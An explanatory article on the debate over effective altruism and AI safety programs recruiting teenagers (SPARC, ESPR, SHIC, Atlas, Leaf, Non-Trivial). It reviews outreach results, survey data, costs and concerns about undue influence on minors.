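# Should effective altruism and AI safety recruit teenagers? The debate and Non-Trivial's part in it

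## What the programs are and what the dispute is about

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement and a set of ideas about using evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. Since 2012, people in and around the movement have run camps, and later workshops, scholarships and online courses, for teenagers who have not yet started university. Many of these programs also cover AI safety, which includes research, policy and organising meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. Supporters think that reaching able people before they choose a degree does an unusual amount of good. Critics doubt the programs' results and worry about adults trying to recruit minors to their cause.

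Leaf, a nonprofit, offers teenagers five-week online courses, such as "The Mathematics of Morality" and "Dilemmas and Dangers in AI", that take about five hours a week. According to Leaf and Non-Trivial's *2026 impact opportunities for pre-college students*, most families pay around $200, and places are free for those who need it. Non-Trivial, which now operates under the same legal entity as Leaf, charges nothing. Its participants begin with a few weeks of research training, and those selected to continue spend eight weeks of the summer on their own project with a mentor. They can apply for $1,000 project grants, and three of them win $10,000 scholarships.

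The pitch to teenagers is about doing something big while young. The *Non-trivial Fellowship* listing on Scholarships.com starts with Mary Shelley, who began *Frankenstein* at 18, and moves on to AI, biosecurity and climate change. The organisers' pitch to other people in EA and AI safety is about recruitment. In *Help us find and support the world's most talented*, an appeal from late summer 2026, Leaf and Non-Trivial invite organisations to come to them when recruiting. They count among their results more than 40 alumni with a role at an EA or AI safety organisation, and others who have started or led university EA groups. The two pitches don't contradict each other, and both include AI, but much of the dispute arises because the organisers describe a project to teenagers and a supply of people to organisations.

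### Why the movement looks to schools

Hazem Hassan, who runs the student EA club at the University of Pennsylvania, introduces newcomers to the movement by comparing the cost of training a guide dog with the cost of preventing blindness. In *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time* (2026), a feature in the university's student magazine, 34th Street Magazine, Hassan says that training one guide dog cost around $40,000 in 2013, while surgery for trachoma, an eye infection that can blind people, cost under $20. The price of one dog could therefore keep 2,000 people from going blind. The figures are rough, but the argument is the standard one that some well-meant donations do far more good than others, so donors should estimate what their money will achieve before they give.

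The same reasoning can be extended to people who do not exist yet, a view EAs call longtermism. On this view, because there could be so many future people, slightly reducing the chance of human extinction can do more good than almost anything anyone could do about poverty today. Brian Berkey, a business ethicist at Penn who gives to the global poor and does not accept the longtermist framework, told the magazine that within it global poverty becomes "a rounding error". Many EAs now rank AI as the most severe extinction threat, which is why the movement came to care about who studies machine learning.

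EAs say AI safety is shorter of talent than of money. Evan Osgood, who went to one of the summer camps as a high school student, learned that the world had about 100 AI safety researchers, compared with thousands of people working to make AI more capable. That count is at least three years old, and a number like that can make a bright 17-year-old feel needed. But people in the field are open about wanting it to grow. The Center for AI Safety's *Field Building Projects* page offers workshops, competitions, fellowships and materials to encourage newcomers to join.

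The usual reason for starting with school students, rather than with adults at university who can already do the work, is timing. Non-Trivial wrote in December 2024 that it wants to reach people before "option-constraining decisions, like what to study at university". Leaf had made the same point a month earlier, saying that teenagers are already choosing subjects and that the adults around them mostly talk about getting into university. Buck Shlegeris (2020), in *Some thoughts on EA outreach to high schoolers*, argued that many EAs had given up on this age group because of evidence that was not entirely relevant, and that school outreach might be competitive with outreach to undergraduates. Shlegeris acknowledged various downsides to targeting younger people but found none of them decisive.

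The long-run idea is a talent pipeline, a series of programs meant to take able people from first contact to work on a chosen problem. Parts of this pipeline already exist. After its winter 2026 courses, Leaf referred 43 graduates to Non-Trivial's spring program, and 20 of them had not applied there on their own. Non-Trivial's alumni have gone on to research programs such as MATS, which trains newcomers to AI safety.

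### Four activities under one name

People in EA usually call all of this "outreach", meaning any effort to introduce people to a set of ideas, whether or not anyone asks them to join anything. The word is too broad for this debate because it covers at least four activities.

- **Teaching ideas** means explaining an argument so that a pupil understands it.
- **Recruiting to a movement** means trying to get the pupil to join.
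- **Searching for talent** means finding unusually able people, often with tests, whatever they happen to believe.
- **Steering a career** means trying to change what someone studies or works on.

A 17-year-old might finish a course able to state the case for AI risk better than the tutor, but think the case is wrong and go on to study medicine. The course would have succeeded as teaching and failed as recruitment. Talent scouts would have found someone good but would have nobody to send to an AI safety lab. Whether the course worked as career advice would depend on what the student was planning before it.

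In a comment under a job advertisement that Non-Trivial posted in October 2023, a prize-winning fellow described planning to work on AI safety, or whatever else was high-impact and fun, after an earlier interest in cybersecurity and finance. The comment shows that the fellow's career plans changed, but not whether the fellow joined a movement or whether anyone tried to get them to join one.

Teaching teenagers contested ideas needs a different defence from recruiting them. Schools routinely teach such ideas with little objection. A recruiter owes a teenager, and probably the parents, a clear statement of what the recruiting is for.

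### Where each program sits

SPARC, the Summer Program for Applied Rationality and Cognition, is the oldest, dating from 2012. It brings together about 30 mathematically gifted students, most of them in high school, for a free camp that lasted two weeks in 2018 and, according to SPARC, ten days in 2026. The camp both teaches students and searches for talent, but accounts differ on whether it also recruits. Its director, Yan Zhang, said in *Teaching Today's AI Students To Be Tomorrow's Ethical Leaders* (Davey, 2018) that the staff talk a lot about EA but "don't push the students to become EA". A former attendee recalled in *SPARC Applications Are Now Live!* that people around the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning techniques, originally set up the camp to interest maths students in EA and AI alignment (the problem of making AI act on human values). The attendee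 added that the focus has since widened. Both accounts can be right, because founders can have a motive that the staff do not press on the students.

Students for High-Impact Charity (SHIC), which started in 2016, went into ordinary schools instead. It ran interactive sessions, mainly for 16- to 18-year-olds, on topics such as how to compare charities. It was the closest of all the programs to plain teaching. The EA Forum's *Students for High-Impact Charity* page notes that the organisers, disappointed with the results they could measure, suspended outreach in 2019.

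ESPR, the European Summer Program on Rationality, also began in 2016, as EuroSPARC. It is run by FABRIC, a nonprofit in Prague. In *Apply to ESPR and PAIR 2026, Rationality and AI Camps*, FABRIC invited 16- to 19-year-olds to Somerset, England, for eleven days, and students aged 16 to 21 to a sister camp on AI and reasoning. Davey described ESPR in 2018 as "explicitly focused on AI risk", whereas FABRIC's 2026 notice lists AI alongside game theory, cryptography, logic and cognitive science. Judging by that notice, ESPR is mostly talent search and teaching, like SPARC. Critics of school outreach also cite a safeguarding failure at ESPR.

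The labels varied most for the Atlas Fellowship, which was described as career steering, movement growth, talent search and teaching. Its founders announced it in April 2022, and it was winding down by November 2023, according to EA Forum's *Atlas Fellowship* page. In its first year the Atlas Fellowship (2022) offered about 100 students aged 14 to 19 a $50,000 scholarship and a summer program in California, which lasted ten to twelve days depending on the year and the source. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that helped fund it and is now called Coefficient Giving, first gave the purpose as helping students into "highly impactful careers" and filed the grant under growing the community that works on global catastrophic risks. It described the work under a later grant as research into "large-scale talent search". In 2023 the Atlas Fellowship itself said it taught better thinking, and it offered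 the risk from artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work) as one elective alongside climate change and ending poverty.

Leaf started in the UK. In May 2023, Harris introduced it in *Staff and mentors needed for Leaf* with a summer fellowship for 16- to 18-year-olds. It now takes ages 15 to 19 online, and it opened to students outside the UK in winter 2026. In Leaf's *Lessons from two years of talent search pilots*, Harris called the early work talent search. Leaf also does real teaching, and the published lesson list for its AI course runs from neural networks through catastrophic risk to bias and deepfakes. But Leaf assesses its impact by looking at how far students' career plans changed and how many newsletter subscriptions it generated for partner organisations, so career steering is a declared aim.

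Non-Trivial began in July 2022 as a free online course in EA ideas. Its founder, Peter McIntyre, had come from 80,000 Hours, an EA careers-advice organisation, and at launch Non-Trivial said the two organisations had much the same aim of getting more people to work on the problems that matter most. A fellowship soon replaced the course. McIntyre's *Non-Trivial Fellowship* (January 2023) describes it as an eight-week online program for pre-university students aged 14 to 20. In the four-week entry program that now precedes it, participants rank global problems and draft a plan for an impactful career, according to Borderless' *Research Foundations Program* listing. Non-Trivial's work is best described as talent search and career steering, though since 2024 the organisers have put more weight on participants forming their own views.

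The arguments about all six programs raise two separate questions. The first is whether early outreach works, by changing what able people go on to do beyond any change that would have happened anyway. The second is whether it is fair to the teenagers even if it works. A camp could be a lovely fortnight without affecting anybody's career. A parent could also reasonably object to how a camp moved 16-year-olds into AI safety, even if it was very good at doing so.

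### Coverage outside the movement

No established newspaper or broadcaster appears to have reported specifically on the recruitment of school pupils into EA or AI safety. National coverage focused on universities. Nitasha Tiku's 2023 article in The Washington Post centred on Stanford, according to the forum post *Washington Post article about EA university groups*. The article's subtitle described a "billionaire-backed movement" that was "recruiting college students to fight killer AI". The Harvard Crimson's *What is Going On With Effective Altruism?*, also from 2023, covered Harvard's own student groups.

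34th Street Magazine, a student magazine at Penn, described Atlas as one of many fellowships of the past decade that aimed, in part, to expose high school students to EA. Osgood became convinced at Atlas that alignment is a serious problem and now does AI safety research at Penn. Samuel Ratnam, who attended both Atlas and Non-Trivial, told the magazine that Non-Trivial left him "AI safety-pilled" and that its worksheets feel like they "indoctrinate you into an ideology". He said he later returned as a facilitator and tried to do the same for others. Another Atlas student, whom the magazine calls Alice, said an instructor took her aside on the last night and argued that biology might explain why men do better in logical pursuits. She was crying by the end of the conversation and kept her distance from EA afterwards.

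These are only three people, and reporters tend to choose vivid cases. Ratnam's remark is still hard to dismiss, because he does alignment research and lives with other AI safety people rather than being a disgruntled ex-member. The magazine did not say when he did his fellowship, so it may have been before Non-Trivial's reported rewrite of its worksheets in 2024.

Families are more likely to come across an enrichment listing. The *European Summer Program on Rationality (ESPR)* page on the website of Homerton College, Cambridge, describes ESPR as a ten-day camp for mathematically talented students. The Perse School's *Perse students chosen for groundbreaking US education project* celebrated four pupils who won places at Atlas in 2022. In April 2026 a school in Poole passed on a flyer from Leaf (2026) with testimonials from maths olympiad qualifiers. These notices present the programs as prizes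 for clever children, which is part of what they are.

The argument has stayed mostly within effective altruism, and most of it has taken place on the EA Forum, the movement's public discussion site. The forum's *Effective altruism outreach in schools* page collects posts from 2019 to 2026, including SHIC's announcement that it was stopping, Shlegeris's defence of such outreach, and several years of reports from Leaf and Non-Trivial. One of the liveliest threads, with 89 comments, began in February 2023 with a question about why 100 high-schoolers needed $50,000 each. Many of the people writing there have run, funded or attended a program, and some have been blunter about their own failures than most charities would be in public. But the figures come largely from organisers who wanted the programs to succeed, and parents are almost absent from the discussion.

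## Whether reaching people before university does more good

The argument in *Some thoughts on EA outreach to high schoolers*, Buck Shlegeris's 2020 defence of school programs, comes down to three premises:

- People who meet EA ideas earlier choose better degrees and, later, better problems to work on.
- Teenagers are easier to reach than older people, because they have more free time and fewer organisations compete for their attention.
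- The school projects failed because they were brief and took almost anyone. Programs that choose their students carefully and keep them for weeks or months should do about as well as university ones.

Someone could accept any one of these and reject the others. This section begins with the failed projects because they left the most data.

### Five students out of 2,580

SHIC ran 106 workshops in 2018, mostly in schools around Vancouver. A quarter of the schools it contacted booked at least one, which was more than the team expected, and many teachers asked the instructors back. Surveys before and after the workshops showed small improvements in students' knowledge and attitudes. But the team cared most about whether students would come to an advanced workshop in their own time. Bullock and Low, in *SHIC Will Suspend Outreach Operations*, gave these figures in early 2019:

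| Stage | Students | Share of the stage before |
|---|---|---|
| Took part in a workshop | 2,580 | |
| Were eligible to hear about advanced workshops | 1,396 | 54% |
| Received an invitation | 508 | 36% |
| Expressed interest | 17 | 3% |
| Attended in November | 5 | 29% |
| Attended in December | 2 | 40% |

Both December students had also come in November, so only five different people attended. The largest drop-off came at the invitation stage. Most of the email addresses belonged to students who had to provide one as part of the full program, so SHIC could infer little from them about who wanted to hear more.

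Bullock and Low offered three explanations and guessed that each was partly true. Email may have been a poor way to follow up, since teenagers don't use it much. Students may have been keen but too busy, or they may have been less keen than the surveys suggested. A later survey might have helped to distinguish between these explanations, but only 37 of the 388 students who received it started it.

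One commenter was frustrated that people were treating this as proof that SHIC hadn't worked. The commenter argued that the team had failed to get the evidence it hoped for and should have kept trying other methods. This objection has some merit. SHIC tested one kind of follow-up, an emailed invitation to a workshop in central Vancouver, and the December session began on a cold, wet Sunday morning near the holidays. Instructors also mostly avoided the phrase "effective altruism", so a student who enjoyed the class might not have known what to look up afterwards. But only 17 of 508 students expressed interest in the first place, and the bad weather doesn't explain that.

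The wider record was not much better. *High School EA Outreach* (Low et al., 2019) collected reports from SHIC and several other projects, including guest talks, student-led clubs and lessons by sympathetic teachers. Brenton Mayer of 80,000 Hours added up the results and found that more than five years of full-time work had led three students to join university groups or change career plans. Another 10 to 20 had eaten less meat or started fundraisers. Mayer thought this was "pretty poor" compared with running a university group.

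Shlegeris replied that this comparison is unfair. Giving a few hours of talks to a few hundred undergraduates, chosen for little except their age, would probably produce results just as weak. The successful university groups can pick from thousands of curious students, and they see the same people for months. Low, a former teacher, had similarly concluded that students were more likely to act when someone on the school staff could stay in contact with them.

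Evidence that selective school programs do better is harder to find. Shlegeris knew of only two, SPARC and ESPR, and said that a decent number of their alumni had gone on to work on the problems EAs rank highest. A commenter on the post could not think of anyone in the UK or EU who had attended those camps or SHIC and was now working full-time on EA, and estimated the conversion rate at below 1%. Others replied that most of ESPR's first students, from 2016, were still at university. Someone who had looked at similar programs was excited about the career paths of a third of the participants, but admitted having had an incentive to be optimistic.

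These estimates count different things, and neither deals with the main difficulty, which is that a camp that admits olympiad medallists will have impressive alumni whatever it teaches them. When Open Philanthropy gave SPARC $304,000 over two years in 2016, it relied largely on its good opinion of several instructors and of the program as a whole. It later made a final "exit grant" of $180,000, according to Open Philanthropy's *SPARC General Support*. Funders leave for many reasons, so the exit is weak evidence for or against the program.

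### When people first heard of EA

Shlegeris recalled asking a small workshop of fairly new longtermists whether they had heard of EA before they were 18. About two thirds raised their hands. David Moss, who analysed the 2019 EA Survey of people in the movement, replied that under 5% of respondents had heard of EA before that age.

A larger survey of similar people suggests that the show of hands at the workshop was unusual. In 2020 Open Philanthropy surveyed 217 people who were doing longtermist work or might do it. Their median age at first contact was 20, and 27% had been 18 or younger. The 27% isn't directly comparable with Moss's figure because it includes 18-year-olds and people who had encountered only related ideas, such as those of the rationality community.

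Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, first wrote that people who got involved at 18 were about as engaged, on average, as those who got involved at 40. After Eli Rose checked the survey data, Todd corrected this to say that those who joined at 18 were substantially more engaged, as were those who joined at 15 to 17. He called the correction an update in favour of reaching young people. Moss then compared them with people who joined at university age, which bears more directly on whether to reach people before university. Engagement was highest among those who joined at 20 and slightly lower, at similar levels, among those who joined at 18, 19 or 21. Those who joined at 15 or 16 were somewhat less engaged, though there were too few of them to be sure.

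A year later, Moss (2021) found the same peak at about age 20 in *EA Survey 2020*, but warned that less engaged people may drop out and stop answering surveys, which would distort the pattern. Among the 2,078 people who answered in 2024, the median age of first getting involved was 24, and the average had risen from about 25 among the earliest joiners to about 28 among recent ones. Many people evidently join after university, so it is still possible to recruit people after 18.

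None of these surveys can show how well early outreach works, because they leave out everyone who heard about EA and walked away. Few members will have heard of EA at 16 if few 16-year-olds ever hear of it, even if teenagers are unusually receptive. Open Philanthropy made a version of this point in 2021, noting that about a quarter of its respondents had encountered the ideas by 18 although few projects aimed at that age group. To judge early outreach, someone would need to know what share of people reached at 16 go on to useful work, and how that compares with people reached at 20.

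Open Philanthropy also asked respondents what the best age to hear about EA would have been. The average answer was 16, and many said that hearing about it then would have changed what they studied. Only five wished they had heard later. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that committed people may exaggerate how receptive their younger selves were, but still took the answers as a meaningful point in favour of school outreach. The sample was also unlikely to include anyone who met EA at 16 and came to regret it.

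### How much the advice is worth at 17

Todd doubted that EA has much to tell school students that they can't hear elsewhere. The advice to go to a good university, keep options open with a quantitative subject, and do internships and interesting projects is sound but widely available. Todd argued that choosing a cause or a charity is different, because some options may be more than 100 times better than others by a person's own values, and few people know that.

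A commenter suggested more specific advice, such as considering economics or philosophy, or thinking twice about medicine, where one extra doctor may make less difference than a student expects. Todd replied that maths and physics leave more options open than economics, but agreed that the point about medicine was less widely known. Medicine is probably the best example for Shlegeris's side, because a British 17-year-old who applies for it is committing to five or six years of study, whereas most American students can choose a major once they are at university. The value of early advice therefore depends a lot on the country and on what the student was about to do.

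Todd also granted that four more years to think about which problem to work on "seems pretty useful". Students could get that benefit even if EA has no special knowledge about degrees, as long as they keep thinking about the question.

Peter Hurford, a co-founder of the research group Rethink Priorities, thought this was one of the hardest parts. A school recruit could drift away during four years of university before having any direct impact. An undergraduate can take a job at an EA organisation fairly soon, while a school student has to find a good university group first. Todd concluded that it would be better to get the university groups right before sending them more people.

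Hurford also worried that good students, who often try to please authority figures, may endorse EA ideas enthusiastically without holding them very strongly. SHIC's results in Vancouver fit this worry, as students gave encouraging feedback in class and then stayed away. This also complicates the premise that teenagers are easier to reach, since a student who agrees readily may agree just as readily with the next impressive adult. The most able teenagers may not have much free time either. A commenter who had taught EA ideas to school students noted that those likely to apply for a prestigious program are often incredibly busy, except in summer.

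### The cost of waiting

A younger recruit also takes longer to start doing useful work. Shlegeris estimated the loss with a discount rate, the percentage by which each year of delay reduces the value of someone's work. At 10% a year, recruiting a first-year high school student is worth about 66% as much as recruiting a first-year undergraduate, because the work starts four years later (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66). Shlegeris thought it plausible that recruiting in high school would be 35% cheaper, which would almost exactly cancel the loss.

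The conclusion is sensitive to both the rate and the age gap:

| Recruit is younger by | 10% a year | 20% a year | 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| 2 years | 81% | 64% | 49% |
| 4 years | 66% | 41% | 24% |

At 20%, recruiting someone four years younger would have to be 59% cheaper to break even. But a 17-year-old is only a year or so behind a first-year undergraduate, so the penalty for a program that mostly takes students near the end of school is much smaller than in Shlegeris's example. All the figures assume that younger recruits are as likely to stay interested as older ones. If Hurford is right that only half as many do, every percentage in the table halves.

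Short AI timelines, meaning forecasts that very powerful AI will arrive within a few years, raise the discount rate. If there is a 20% chance each year that safety work will stop being able to make a difference, the effect is the same as a 20% discount rate, and the recruit who is four years younger is worth 41% as much as the older one. A firm deadline counts even more against recruiting younger people. If the decisive period ends in four years, a 15-year-old who takes the usual route will still be an undergraduate, and a better choice of degree will have come too late to help with AI.

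Supporters could reply that forecasts may be wrong, that other problems will remain, or that able teenagers can contribute without a degree. But the last reply changes the case for starting early. Shlegeris mostly wanted to improve decisions whose benefits build over a career, whereas a program for people with four years left would need to help them do useful work almost immediately.

### Paying for exceptional teenagers

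The Atlas Fellowship was the most expensive attempt to act on the idea that selection matters. Its founders argued in 2022 that too few talented people were working on the world's problems, while "much of the world's talent is stuck in high school", trying to get into elite universities. Open Philanthropy and the FTX Future Fund gave $5 million each, according to the EA Forum, and Open Philanthropy added $1.8 million that December.

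The critic who questioned the $50,000 scholarships on the forum in February 2023 was a SPARC alum whom Atlas had rejected. Counting $6.74 million in scholarships, finalists' prizes and a project fund, plus an allowance for staff, venues and travel, the critic estimated a cost of $80,000 to $90,000 per fellow, enough to save more than 20 lives through the Against Malaria Foundation. SPARC and ESPR already attracted gifted students without such scholarships, and the critic suspected that $5,000 with no conditions would draw just as many good applicants.

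Defenders answered that a few people account for most of the impact, so an extra $45,000 is cheap if it attracts one extraordinary student who will achieve more than ten very good ones. One commenter added that if many fellows came from rich families, as the critic had heard, Atlas would need to offer more money to get their attention. The argument holds only if Atlas could recognise the extraordinary student at 16 or 17 and that student would not have applied for less. Shlegeris had warned that talent is harder to assess at that age, and neither side had much more than a guess about how much money was needed to attract such students.

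Several fellows also replied. One described a poll by co-founder Jonas Vollmer that 50 to 60 fellows had answered. Only seven said their parents were already paying for everything, and nine had full scholarships, while 36 said a full scholarship would help their career or reduce their loans. The critic objected that people had an incentive to say yes if they thought more money might follow. The fellow who described the poll had a place at Cambridge but might have to turn it down because of the cost. Another could afford university but said the award let them consider a gap year at a company that might not pay. These replies show that the money was useful to some recipients, but not that it was the best use of $50,000.

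Atlas Fellowship reported that its 111 first-year participants rated the program 9 out of 10, and that the median fellow went from using reasoning techniques about monthly to about weekly. The organisers judged the program fairly transformative for around 30% of fellows. They measured change by comparing fellows' answers with their earlier ones. Comparing fellows with finalists who narrowly missed a place would have been much more informative, because those students were probably similar in ability and ambition.

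Atlas closed that November. In the Atlas Fellowship's *November 2023 Update*, Vollmer wrote that funders were unlikely to support growth to hundreds of students a year. Vollmer also wrote that the program had helped exceptional young people pursue ambitious projects, but "to a lesser degree than I initially hoped". The update included no figures on this and did not compare the applicants attracted by $50,000 with those attracted by $10,000.

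Vollmer's remaining reason was the speed of progress in AI. Vollmer and other staff expected to do more good by working on AI safety themselves than by continuing to run the program. Six months later, Leaf drew a different lesson from its own pilots and planned to expand its online courses, which cost far less per student. Cheaper courses address the complaint about $50,000 scholarships, but their students still need years to finish their education.

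## Influence, consent and safety when the audience is under 18

Critics of school outreach object to undue influence, not to the ordinary influence that parents, teachers and coaches try to have on teenagers. Undue influence means using authority, money or friendship to get someone's agreement without giving them a fair chance to think it over. It is close to manipulation, which *Defining Manipulation* (2025) describes as influence that fails to respect a person's "capacity for reflective and deliberative choice". Manipulation doesn't have to involve lying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives charm, guilt and exaggeration as examples of what someone might try after failing to persuade by argument.

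*Autonomy and manipulation in social movements* (2023), by the forum writer SeaGreen, applied this idea to retreats run by social movements. Organisers might say they invite young people because they are open-minded, choose a remote venue because it is free from distraction, and build a community because people need support. A cynic would say they pick people who are easy to influence, take them away from whatever grounds them, and make it hard for them to change their minds later. SeaGreen thought the organisers' version was too naive and the cynic's was probably too harsh.

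Both versions fit almost any summer camp, including one that only teaches maths. Four tests help to separate ordinary teaching from undue influence:

| Test | Ordinary teaching | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Do the organisers disclose their aim? | Students and parents know what the organisers and funders hope will happen | Students find out later that the course was also meant to recruit them |
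| Do they welcome dissent? | A good argument against the tutor's view gets as much attention as one for it | Tutors treat disagreement as a misunderstanding |
| Does agreement bring money or status? | Prizes go to good work, whatever its conclusion | Grants, praise and introductions go to those who agree |
| Is it easy to leave? | A student can stop and keep their friends and plans | Leaving means losing friends, a career plan or a sense of purpose |

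Failing one test isn't enough to condemn a program. School, for example, is hard for pupils to leave, and they soon learn which answers examiners like. But the syllabus is public, and a history teacher gains little if a pupil becomes a historian. A program that offers large awards, as Atlas did, has more reason to be careful about the other three tests.

### Why age matters

The argument against recruiting teenagers has two factual premises: that teenagers defer to impressive adults more than older people do, and that EA demands a lot from the people who join. If recruiters need a stronger justification when people defer easily and the demands are large, then they need a stronger one for recruiting teenagers than for recruiting adults.

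Supporters of outreach partly accept the premise about deference. In *Some thoughts on EA outreach to high schoolers*, Shlegeris listed as a possible benefit that young people might be easier to convert because "they have lower standards for whether someone is knowledgeable or interesting". A critic could quote the same words as an objection. One commenter, who had gone to ESPR at 17, thought it had greatly increased the good they would do in their life. They still found outreach to school students more ethically questionable than outreach to undergraduates, because school students are more impressionable, but admitted that any age line was somewhat arbitrary.

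An American economics teacher saw how quickly teenagers' resistance can disappear after asking a class of high school seniors to read an essay on high-impact careers by Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours. The students arrived with unprompted objections. They said the advice would lead to burnout, suited people-pleasers, or ignored the value of ordinary jobs such as shipping logistics. One student was angry that so much of the essay was about helping others and so little about joy. The teacher enjoyed the objections, took notes, and went back through the text with the class. The next day the students had no objections left, which mildly disappointed the teacher.

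A reader of this account wondered whether the students had changed their minds or just found it easier to agree. Either is possible. The students clearly could argue back and the teacher welcomed it, so the account is not evidence of undue influence. But it shows that students can stop dissenting overnight even when their teacher wants them to dissent, so if a tutor hopes for agreement, getting it is weak evidence that the students are persuaded.

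The other premise, that EA is demanding, is true of some programs and not others. EA can affect what someone studies, where they work, what they eat and how much they give away. One commenter on Shlegeris's post called EA's values "more totalizing" than most alternatives, meaning that they take over more of a person's life, and thought they were harder to drift away from. Shlegeris worried that very young recruits might give up interests such as maths for fun because AI safety seemed more important, and become worse thinkers. Another commenter pointed out that students don't have to accept all of EA, and might benefit from learning only that some charities do far more good than others. The premise therefore applies most to programs that try to steer careers, and hardly at all to an 80-minute lesson on comparing charities.

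The usual reply is that teenagers will be influenced by something anyway, so EAs may as well share their own values carefully. One woman who had found EA at 16 said that morally serious teenagers will find a cause regardless, perhaps climate activism or socialism. Some will find EA without a program. In Harris's *Empirical data on how teenagers hear about EA* (2023), 63 British teenagers interested in EA reported where they had first heard of it. Of these, 22% named Leaf and 11% Non-Trivial, while 21% named friends, 14% school and 10% the philosopher Peter Singer. The former member in *An interview with someone who left Effective Altruism* (2024) first came across EA's ideas at 16 or 17, when a philosophy class covered Singer's essay on famine.

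Another commenter answered that the amount of influence matters, and that most teenagers never encounter such strong, deliberate influence towards any set of ideas. This seems right about the typical teenager. Reading Singer for homework is very different from spending eight weeks with a mentor who hopes you will change your career. But churches and the youth wings of political parties also deliberately recruit teenagers, and some ask a lot of them. The difference from EA is that parents who send a child to a church youth group know what the church hopes for.

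### "Convert" and the missing name

Commenters on Shlegeris's post argued about the word "convert". One advised EAs to avoid it because it made people uncomfortable and could damage the movement's reputation. Shlegeris replied that it was standard marketing language. Someone else objected that marketers use "conversion" for a specific action, such as buying a product, and that without such an action the word sounds religious. This commenter thought it especially dangerous to use about high schoolers, given the cults and near-cults that had arisen in communities close to EA. On the other side, one person worried that policing language would discourage outreach, and said they would have trusted EA less if it had seemed too polished.

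Dropping the word wouldn't change much if the aim stayed the same. A recruiter who privately hopes to convert teenagers but talks only about "exposure to ideas" becomes less honest. One participant proposed a different aim, to give people information that helps them make better decisions "by their own lights". The people running a program with that aim should be content when a student hears the case for AI safety and sensibly chooses something else.

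SHIC had faced a similar question because its instructors usually avoided the term "effective altruism", a habit that one reader of Bullock and Low's post called "mildly dishonest". Low replied that the team had discussed this a lot and thought the term might put off some teachers and parents. They also wanted to keep the two brands apart, so that poor work by SHIC would not reflect badly on EA and a scandal in EA would not ruin SHIC. SHIC's website still referred to EA, and its instructors used the term in advanced workshops. Teachers also received copies of *Doing Good Better*, an introduction to EA, to lend to interested students.

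Keeping the brands apart is an ordinary reason to leave out the name. The worry about parents is harder to defend, because parents who would object to the name would also want to know it. The omission probably did little harm at SHIC, since most students had only one lesson. It would matter much more in a program that lasted months and measured its success by changes in career plans.

Non-Trivial's disclosure looks mixed on this test. *Online incubator with mentorship*, a listing on the movement's own opportunities board, categorises the program under "Building effective altruism" and includes increased engagement with EA among its routes to impact. The description below those labels is about research skills and global problems. After the 2022 launch, a high school student praised Non-Trivial for "subtly teaching EA principles". Non-Trivial's website explains the organisation's relationship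 with EA, and a former EA teenager who had several worries about such programs thought it did so well. But a student who finds the program on a scholarship site might never see that explanation.

### People who found EA as teenagers

Many who met EA young are glad they did. One EA set up a group chat with several people who had found the movement while at school and asked how it had gone for them. One member of the chat thought their life would have been a lot worse without the ideas. Another had gone from having few friends to having many. A third, Celeste, who had left the family home at 17, found that life improved immediately after moving near other EAs at about 18. A Non-Trivial prize winner, whose team had written a policy proposal on information security at AI companies, said the fellowship had shown that nothing was stopping them from contributing straight away.

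The people in the chat also had reservations. Celeste thought it was almost always bad to belong to only one community. A professor who had come across Singer's argument as a child worried that people under about 25 are prone to extremes, and that the idea of always doing the most good could make them unhappy. The woman who expected serious teenagers to find a cause anyway was tired of defending her beliefs among people who treated utilitarianism (roughly, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing) as obviously true.

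In *The Road You Might Want To Take*, a young writer called Arjun described finding EA while unsure what life after school would look like. A community doing something impactful seemed like a "no-brainer", and EA quickly became part of Arjun's identity. Arjun later wished that people had spent more time describing worldviews and less prescribing one, which might have been better for Arjun's mental health. Arjun thought discussions of AI safety had probably caused more of the distress than EA in general. Arjun also disliked a celebrity culture at EA conferences, where some people's opinions seemed to carry extra weight because of who they knew.

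Arjun named Leaf and Non-Trivial as the most prominent programs for teenagers but did not blame either for these experiences. Arjun also described the post as uncertain and mostly anecdotal. Jonah, who helps run both programs, replied that the team was "definitely thinking about these topics" and offered to talk. The reply was friendly but gave no specifics, which are in Non-Trivial's own reviews of autonomy and safety.

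People who stay in EA can also be distressed about AI. Hassan, the president of the Penn club, found EA in high school and told 34th Street Magazine that AI risk had made him less happy and less excited about the far future. As he noted, this doesn't make the ideas wrong. But a teacher who explains a frightening argument to a 16-year-old still has to consider how the student will feel afterward, particularly if the course is online and the student is alone.

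The test about leaving is the hardest for an outsider to check. In *Pitfalls to consider when community-building with young people*, Fran (2023) argued that EA can give a young person a career path, a sense of meaning and a group of friends together, so giving up one may mean losing the others. Fran described an imaginary undergraduate whose friends are all EAs, who feels that only a job at an EA organisation is acceptable and tolerates poor working conditions to get one. Fran did not know how often this happens but expected the pressures to be stronger for high school students. In a comment, an older member recalled visibly offending a college-aged EA by saying that the movement's collapse would be inconvenient but not devastating.

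Alice, the Atlas student whose last night at the camp ended in tears, was formally free to leave that conversation. The instructor had set a timer on his phone and said she could go when it rang, but she stayed because she wanted to answer him. Her account suggests that being free to leave does not help a student much if she feels she has to win the argument first. She also told 34th Street Magazine that three different men had challenged her beliefs over the two weeks, and she asked for a pseudonym because she had already faced a backlash for criticising EA.

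All of this testimony is self-selected. The people in the group chat had mostly stayed close to EA, the prize winner was commenting under a job advertisement, and people with a grievance have a reason to speak to a reporter. People who found a course mildly interesting and then forgot about it have little reason to write a forum post. The accounts show that some teenagers benefit and some are hurt, but not how many.

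### An invented example: dropping medicine

Suppose a 16-year-old in England has planned for years to become a doctor. After an online course with a unit on AI risk, the student drops the plan, swaps A-level chemistry for further maths, and hopes to work on AI safety. Career-steering programs hope to affect decisions like this one.

The decision alone doesn't show whether the course did anything wrong. Suppose the advertisement said the funders hoped some students would go into AI safety, the tutor asked everyone to write the best case against worrying about AI, the top prize went to a malaria project, and the student discussed the choice with an aunt who is a doctor. The parents might still hate the decision, but they would have little reason to complain about how the course was run.

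Now imagine that the advertisement mentioned only research skills. When the student said that doctors save lives too, the tutor replied that most people get past that objection. The best-connected mentors and the student's new friends spent their time with students who had chosen AI. The student makes the same decision, and it might be right, but the student never had a fair chance to decide otherwise.

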